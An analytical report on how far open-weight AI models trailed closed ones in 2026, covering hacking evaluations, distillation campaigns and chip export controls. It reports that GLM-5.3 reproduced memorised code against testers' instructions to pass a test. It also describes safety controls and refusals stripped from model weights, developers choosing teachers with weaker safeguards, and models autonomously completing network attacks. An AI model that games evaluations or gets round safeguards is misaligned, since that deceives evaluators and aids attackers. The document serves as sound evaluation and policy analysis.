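Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one index. In October 2025 it used the index to measure how many months later the best open-weight models reached each score than the best closed models, going back to January 2023. The average gap was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, which the group summarised as about three months. Epoch counted an open-weight model as level if the remaining difference in scores could be due to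 chance. DeepSeek-V2 therefore counted as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. The gap varied a lot over time. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 was level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

Epoch AI's next estimate covered every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six if an open-weight model had to outscore a closed one to count as having caught up.

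The measured lag depends on whether small leads count, as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows. Released on 20 April, it scored 151.6, compared with 150 for GPT-5, from August 2025, and 153.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025. If any lead counts, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. If Gemini 3 Pro's two-point lead is within the margin of error, the lag is shorter. The rise in the estimated lag from about three months to four is not good evidence that the gap widened, because the method changed and four months lies within the earlier confidence interval.

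*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on a common scale. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released.

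These lags are so short partly because Raschka counts from release days, when the lag is at its lowest. The models also come from different periods, and the indexes use different tests. A lenient definition of catching up can't be the reason, because Raschka's rule resembles the stricter of Epoch's two.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models on 3 December, nearly three months further behind than the best Chinese open-weight model. If Congress followed the two House chairmen and barred contractors from using Chinese models in federal work, contractors who need to run a model on their own machines would lose about three months of progress.

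Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open AI, measured the lag in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) using time horizons estimated by METR, a research group. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human work, that it completes half the time. Mozilla found that open models reach a given horizon about 4.4 months after closed ones, and that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lag means closed models can do tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup>).

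In Mozilla's fit, the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla calls its fit a simplified reproduction, and few open models have a measured horizon, so the faster rate is weak support for a forecast.

The US government's testing body, CAISI, has found longer lags. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, about eight months behind the frontier. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that model, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

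### Hacking ability

Most of the 2026 restrictions were about hacking, so the lag in hacking ability matters more for judging them than the lag in general ability. In July, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks and on a simulated company network. The 18 easiest short tasks suit a person with a technical background and little security experience, and the 8 hardest need someone with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

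On the simulated network, a model had to carry out a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, before stalling at around step 11. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper Anthropic model that was seven months old and had never been at the frontier for hacking. AISI considers these results weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

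AISI's range of four to seven months comes from these two results for GLM-5.2. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in its unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed somewhat. CAISI used partly different tests and also found GLM-5.2 as good at hacking as Opus 4.6.

The open-weight models were much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. This comparison favors the cheaper model in each pair because it excludes every task that model sometimes failed. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI calculated all these costs from the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4 Pro on the network about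 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help with steps that a model completes occasionally, but not with steps it can't do at all.

The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used the same simulated network and ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that covers 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. A model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can, and its score is the share of milestones it reaches. At the last milestone, the attacker can run any code on the target.

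Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 did not reach the last milestone on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it on 20 on average. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directs it and gives it a way in. The simulated network has no defenders, though, and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

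The institutes called the assessment preliminary, and the overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability depends on ExploitBench alone. The test still shows that a model's lag in general ability can be a bad guide to its lag in a particular skill. Kimi K3 was about three months behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, yet it finished none of the ExploitBench attacks, while the leading models finished about half.

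Two broader studies found similar lags. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used 291 tasks and ten security professionals to estimate time horizons for hacking. It found open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October, Epoch AI placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier, according to *Open-weight models*, its dated list of measurements. The list also gives a lag of about seven months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, so open models trail by more than four months in at least one skill besides hacking.

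| Measurement | What the testers compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, from January 2023 | About 3 months (3.5 before rounding) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months in general ability, 4 in hacking |
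| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on a simulated network |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking tasks by length | 5.7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of general tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

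### Why the estimates differ

Public benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to do well on them. An analysis of 17 benchmarks put open models four to six months behind closed ones on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. CAISI found the same pattern in programming. On a well-known public benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%, but on a private one that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it as significantly worse than that of the older Opus 4.6.

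Leaked questions are probably only part of the explanation. Easy tests hide differences between strong models because they all score near the top. In CAISI's comparison, all five models scored at least 95% on each of three mathematics benchmarks. Private benchmarks can also exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, and a badly configured server lowers a model's scores. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

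Even on a private test of real software, a model can score well by remembering code from its training. Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when the testers forbade it. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so the problem inflates scores for both open and closed models, and its effect on the lag between them is unclear.

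The lag also depends on the kind of task. AISI's two figures for the same model differ by almost three months because the network test requires long planning and the short tasks don't. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 took first place in a website-building contest. On long professional tasks, however, Fable 5 led it by 92 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. By the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. An organisation that only wants web pages faces no lag, but one that wants an agent to carry out a long attack or audit may wait more than half a year for an open-weight model that can do it.

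The measured lag also depends on how reliably a model must succeed. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's network, and Kimi K3 completed it about three months after Mythos Preview was announced. That is the lag if one success is enough. But Kimi K3 succeeded in only one run out of ten, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven, a rate no open-weight model in these tests had reached.

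Testers also differ in how hard they try to bring out a model's ability, and this can affect results more than the choice of model. Lyptus raised GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 by allowing it ten million tokens instead of two million. The firm estimates that time horizons double every 5.7 months, so this increase equals about ten months of progress, more than any lag in the table. A lag measured with equal budgets may therefore be a poor guide when a well-funded attacker uses an open model against a defender who spends less.

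Smaller testing choices also affect the results. GLM-5.2's scores on the mathematics benchmarks fell by 5 to 10% when CAISI left out the instructions that Z.ai recommends. The model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report, with a standard error of 0.9, and 24% in the joint report with AISI two weeks later. AISI believes it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't adapt its tools to them.

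Nobody outside the companies knows how capable their best private models are. Raschka compares open models only with closed models that the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI thinks its four-month estimate may understate the true gap for this reason, and because open models do worse on private benchmarks. The starting date matters for a policy of restricted access because selected partners had Mythos Preview nine weeks before the public could use Fable 5. A lag measured from general release leaves out those nine weeks of the defenders' head start.

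These problems mostly suggest that the true lag in hacking is closer to seven months than four for an attacker who needs reliable results on long tasks. It may be four months or less for an attacker who can afford many attempts or needs only a short task done.

### Whether withheld abilities exist elsewhere

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, and several groups tried to find out directly whether anyone else already had the abilities it was withholding. An average lag can't show whether others have a particular ability.

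Aisle, the security company that Schneier cites, tested small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, on flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models detected a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was harder. One open-weight model worked out the whole problem, another worked out part of it, and a third labelled the code safe.

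Aisle's staff had cut out the faulty function in each case, so the models did not have to search for it. In the FreeBSD case, the staff also described what the function did and where its input came from. The models then answered one question about whether the code was secure. Fort states that the experiments do not show that open models can find and exploit such a flaw from start to finish. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the sceptics' arguments, makes this its main objection to how commentators used the result.

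A reader of the article, Chase Brower, then gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Aisle followed up by running six models three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only one model got every run right. The repaired function closely resembles faulty code, so the models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code. Still, someone who used most of these models to scan a whole operating system would have to check a great many false reports.

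Schneier credits the result partly to a better harness, but this confuses two different pieces of Aisle's work. The small models in the published test had no harness. Aisle also has a sophisticated system that has found more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects, but it uses a range of models, including Anthropic's. In a discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort objected that critics were confusing what he called toy experiments with the company's real discoveries, which he believes match Mythos and sometimes surpass it. Aisle sells this system, so it has an interest in claiming that the system matters more than the model. Its discoveries are good evidence that defenders could find serious flaws without Mythos, but not that an amateur with a cheap model could.

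Sceptics also argued that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public on 23 April, was as good as Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, and that AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models. But Epoch AI explains that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's partners had a stronger one. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy to distinguish the two models.

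AISI retested the stronger version in May. It completed the 32-step network in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 it completed a second network that no model had finished before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In CAISI's July figures, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% on a set of hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a difference that could be chance. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 40.7%. So just over two weeks after Anthropic withheld Mythos, the public had a model, GPT-5.5, that was as good at solving hacking puzzles but not as good at building attacks, and it came with OpenAI's safeguards.

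Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index and reached a similar view. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in building exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The evidence for a leap in finding flaws was much weaker. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic was also paying for much of its partners' use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Epoch thinks Mythos's main advantages in this work are that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws are serious. Both help defenders with few staff, and most of Aisle's small models failed because they raised false alarms.

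Open-weight models then began to build attacks as well. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 after Z.ai released it in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Only about a month earlier, Kimi K3 had not completed any exploits. These figures aren't comparable with the 20 out of 41 in the joint test, because the newer American models in that test may have been stronger than Mythos Preview and the testers may have used different settings.

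If Z.ai kept to its timetable, it published the weights at the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but one open-weight developer reached that level on this benchmark in under three. Anthropic has an interest in showing that open-weight models are dangerous, but it was also conceding here that a competitor had matched its restricted model.

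GLM-5.3 still trailed Mythos on some measures. On Epoch's broader index, it is six to seven months behind. It also completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 long attack scenarios at least once, though this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security. Irregular had first seen similar progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025.

Exploits seem unlikely to stay scarce, because they now cost little to build. In one of Anthropic's exercises, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits for six releases of Firefox at roughly $1,000 each, using flaws that Mozilla had fixed in its published code but had not yet delivered to users. Withholding the best closed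 model does nothing about this threat now, and the remedy is for software companies to deliver their fixes sooner.

### Restraint by developers of open models

Published weights can't be recalled, so developers of open-weight models have to act before release. Z.ai warned in August that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company writes that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on exploitation benchmarks. The two models share a base model, and all of GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from a large body of text.

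The two weeks gave defenders a little warning, but Anthropic got around the safety controls with fairly simple techniques. It also altered the weights to weaken the model's refusals, and the altered model could still do most of its normal work. Even unaltered open models often refuse only openly malicious requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of plainly harmful requests but none of ten technical tasks in building exploits. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop AISI and CAISI from testing it on the same kind of work.

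## Enforcement records: copied models, smuggled chips and rented compute

Comparative tests show how far open-weight models trail closed ones, but not how open-weight developers narrowed the gap. Part of the explanation is in the records of companies that banned accounts, prosecutors who charged smugglers and officials who closed loopholes in export rules. Nearly all of these records concern China, whose developers publish the strongest open-weight models. The United States has tried since 2022 to keep the most advanced chips out of China.

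The records include only the leakage that someone noticed, so a rising count may mean more leakage or better detection. The people who publish the records also have a stake in the findings. For example, an AI company that reports copying by foreign rivals strengthens the case for restricting those rivals, and it holds the data that outsiders would need to check its claims.

### How one model learns from another

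In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, usually through accounts opened under false names.

The teacher model's answers are the simplest training material. The reasoning it writes out before answering is more valuable, because the student model can learn the steps as well as the result. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts at a task, so that training can reward the better ones.

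The number of requests is a poor measure of what the student model learned. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that most distillation is fairly benign data processing, in which a developer uses many tokens to clean and refine existing data and ends up with a few good tokens.

### The disclosures of 2026

Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities anyway. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for almost four-fifths of the exchanges. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while the company was still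 training its model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new version within a day.

Most of the access came through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to particular companies based on internet addresses, payment methods and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this evidence, although Anthropic says other companies saw the same actors on their own services in some cases.

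None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied similar claims, according to TechRadar, and said that Beijing takes intellectual property protection seriously. Moonshot later told a Chinese newspaper that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from architectural changes. Critics accused Anthropic of double standards, Fortune (2026) reported. Interconnects judged the likely effect of the copying "very mixed" and DeepSeek's share of it quite small, but acknowledged that nobody knows how much use went undetected.

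The numbers then grew quickly. In June Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). By September Anthropic had identified campaigns by seven Chinese developers, which it described in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The daily averages in this table are the reported totals divided by the number of days.

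| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Daily average in the later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | None | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
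| MiniMax | 13 million | No total given | Unknown |
| SenseTime | None | No total given | Unknown |

DeepSeek's total is about 80 times larger in September than in February, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. In the summer, Anthropic found that DeepSeek and Moonshot were secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as their own. They kept some of these exchanges for training, so the later totals mix copying with serving customers. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which would hardly appear in a count of its own requests.

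The practice also affects testing, because anyone who compared models through Moonshot's or DeepSeek's own service at that time may have partly measured Claude. Results from downloaded weights, such as those CAISI got by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, don't have this problem.

American officials have made the same accusation in stronger terms. In September the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies that they said had been extracting material from American models since 2024 (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)). CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. This is hard to reconcile with an April White House memorandum in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the copies do not reproduce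 the full abilities of American models (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026)).

Anthropic argues that rapid Chinese progress doesn't show that export controls have failed, because much of that progress came from copying American models, and copying on a large scale needs advanced chips. Its evidence only partly supports this conclusion. The argument may be true, but it makes the controls hard to judge, because slow Chinese progress would count as success and fast progress as evidence of copying. Experts cited in Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* (2026) argue that distillation alone can't explain how quickly the Chinese models are improving.

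### What distillation can and cannot transfer

The campaigns concentrated on programming, software tool use, long tasks and general reasoning. Anthropic reports that its own experiments produced significant gains in these areas with fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers had collected. But a developer that trains on another model's answers gets neither that model's weights nor the methods that produced them, so it still needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it further.

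Safeguards don't transfer either. Many are separate classifiers that run on the provider's servers, and the student model isn't trained on them. A developer that wants its model to refuse dangerous requests has to train it to do so.

It is less clear whether a student model can acquire abilities that the teacher's safeguards block. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 may be much weaker at hacking than at general tasks because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, which would make answers to them scarce in any training data collected from Claude. This fits the test results, but so does the simpler possibility that Moonshot didn't train its model much for hacking. Anthropic is more pessimistic. It found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help produce dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the exchanges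 it was trained on contain little about either, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything.

Z.ai's development of GLM-5.3 suggests that one company's safeguards have limited reach. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers first tried to collect hacking solutions from Fable, gave up when its safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to another American company's best model. They used an older Claude model mainly to grade the answers. They chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. GLM-5.3 later came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn browser flaws into attacks.

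Fable's safeguards seem to have protected it from copying, but they could not keep hacking skills from a developer that had another strong model to copy. It is uncertain how much copying contributed to GLM-5.3's abilities, because Z.ai also built its own hacking exercises from public records of software flaws, and Anthropic, which made the accusation, also ran the ExploitBench comparison.

### What the countermeasures achieved

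Anthropic responded by making Claude's reasoning harder to collect. Claude now gives users a summary instead of its full reasoning, classifiers look for attempts to extract the original, and owners of suspicious accounts must prove their identity. On 12 October the company reported that developers were extracting 90% to 99% less reasoning than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It said its system mistakenly blocks fewer than 0.1% of innocent requests.

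The reduction covers only extraction that Anthropic can see. If some developers found a route that the company hasn't noticed, the measured amount would fall even though the copying continued. But two people familiar with the Chinese companies told Reuters that the safeguards have worked. One said they had helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship model, and another said they had slowed Moonshot, according to The Business Times' version of the story, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. This is better evidence than Anthropic's own figures, because it comes from people close to the other side and contradicts Moonshot's public position. However, the sources are anonymous, and a company that is late with a product may prefer to blame American measures.

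As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to copy, Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's, according to the person who described the slowdown. A single company's defences may therefore delay copiers less than its own figures suggest, unless the other leading developers adopt similar ones. Google and Meta didn't immediately comment.

The defences have drawbacks for ordinary users. Xataka reports that in March Anthropic quietly introduced a system that looked for signs such as Chinese time zones, and withdrew it after a researcher discovered it and critics objected. Anthropic also says it has turned away significant revenue, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

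### Chip rules from 2025 to 2026

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put model weights under export control, would also have controlled where American AI chips went worldwide. It sorted importing countries into three tiers (ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*). It tightened controls on advanced chips and created exceptions for lower-risk buyers and data centres, according to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office.

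The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, but its text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when the bureau formally removed it and noted that it "has never been enforced" (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). Its effect on the spread of AI is therefore unknown, so it is not evidence for or against export controls.

Meanwhile, the United States loosened its policy on selling chips to China. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for licensed sales. A company could ship to China no more than half as many of a given chip as it shipped to customers in the United States, and the Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. Washington has since allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200, but Chinese companies still can't buy the newer Blackwell chips, according to The Tech Portal's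 *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). President Trump defended the distinction in November, calling sales of the less advanced chips "a good thing, not a bad thing", as quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling leaves few records, so estimates of its scale vary widely. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

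Even the low end of that range would be enough for a large training run if one buyer had all the chips. At about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips could do a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under four months at full speed, or in about a year at the lower speeds typical of real training. But smugglers sell to many buyers, and chips scattered among them can't train one large model together.

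In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them, and Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

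At roughly $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy a little over 5,000 chips, about 4% of the median estimate for 2024. Either investigators catch a small part of the trade or the estimate is too high, and prosecutions can't show which. A single new case can also greatly change the total value of known cases. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* mentions allegations, in a controversy surrounding the server maker Super Micro, that intermediaries smuggled $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, more than fifteen times the value in the Hsu case.

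Other evidence of diversion is more fragmentary. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that restricted Nvidia chips were found in a data centre used by China Telecom. The US government has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, which would help officials detect smuggling but would not show how much goes undetected.

### Rented compute

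Chinese companies could rent chips instead of smuggling them. Until November 2026, American export rules applied to shipments of chips but not to remote use, so a company that couldn't import a Blackwell chip could legally use one in a Malaysian data centre over the internet.

Officials had plenty of warning 22 months before the government acted. In a January 2025 ChinaTalk discussion, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He added that Malaysia had built about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese firms, and that this roughly matched Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024.

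Moonshot seems to have benefited from the interval. According to Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the White House has stated that the company trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand (Hindustan Times, *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*). If so, Moonshot used a widely known gap to train one of the strongest open-weight models.

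The Commerce Department issued its new rule on 16 November, four days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Reports had linked him to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips in two years. Megaspeed denies diverting any to China. Fedasiuk believes the affair greatly affected the government's willingness to act, which suggests that the timing owed more to politics than to any new discovery about rented compute.

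Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to supply covered chips to any data centre that will give companies based in Macau, or in a group of countries that includes China and Russia, more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide. The limit applies to a single site or to linked sites combined. Data centres and exporters must find out who owns their customers, and the rule also covers intermediaries who train models for restricted companies. Most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements. Officials decide applications case by case, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

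The limit still lets Chinese developers rent enough computing power to fine-tune models, run experiments or train smaller systems, but not enough to train the next frontier model in a reasonable time. A cluster of 750 H100s would need about five months at full speed to complete a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the European Union's threshold for a model with systemic risk, and more than four years for 10<sup>26</sup>.

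Fedasiuk says that the department's lawyers concluded in the mid-2000s that it had no authority to license remote computing. The new rule applies its main requirement to the export of the chips. A data centre that already serves restricted customers must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing future supplies. This approach looks easier to defend legally than the June directive on Fable, which treated the use of a model as an export, but it gives officials the most influence over operators who still want to buy American chips.

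Companies changed their plans even before the 90 days had passed. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the region now has more capacity than it can use. If that lasts, it will be evidence, independent of anyone's accusation, that Chinese demand was large. The excess capacity also means that local data centre owners bear part of the cost.

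### How much the restrictions explain

Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One of Reuters' sources said the model was late partly because of safeguards against distillation, and that the new computing rule could push the launch into 2027. Tom's Hardware relies on the Reuters report but attributes the delay to reduced access to chips. The computing rule took effect only on 19 November and gives existing providers until mid-February to obtain licences, so it can hardly have caused a delay in November.

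The model's size may also have mattered. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, about four times as many as the model Z.ai had been improving until then. In late November the company released GLM-5.4, a redesigned version of that smaller model, and says it performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, better design can make up for some missing compute.

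Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers. One of Reuters' sources said the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year if it loses all overseas access, since capacity in China couldn't fill the gap. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot is already looking for capacity in Europe, but the worldwide limit also applies there.

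Less frequent releases would increase the average capability lag. Suppose each Moonshot model arrives two months behind the best closed models, about where Raschka placed Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the lag then grows until the next release. The lag would average five months with a release every six months, and eight months with a release every twelve. This assumes that no other open-weight developer releases a better model in between, and that the shortage doesn't make Moonshot's models arrive further behind.

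Tom's Hardware gives a higher estimate than this, saying Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, compared with three to six months before. It gives no method or source for the nine months. It also cites the large gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index, but acknowledges that recent changes to the index lowered Chinese models' scores. American companies also released unusually strong models in the autumn. The index changes and the new releases would both have widened the measured gap without any restriction.

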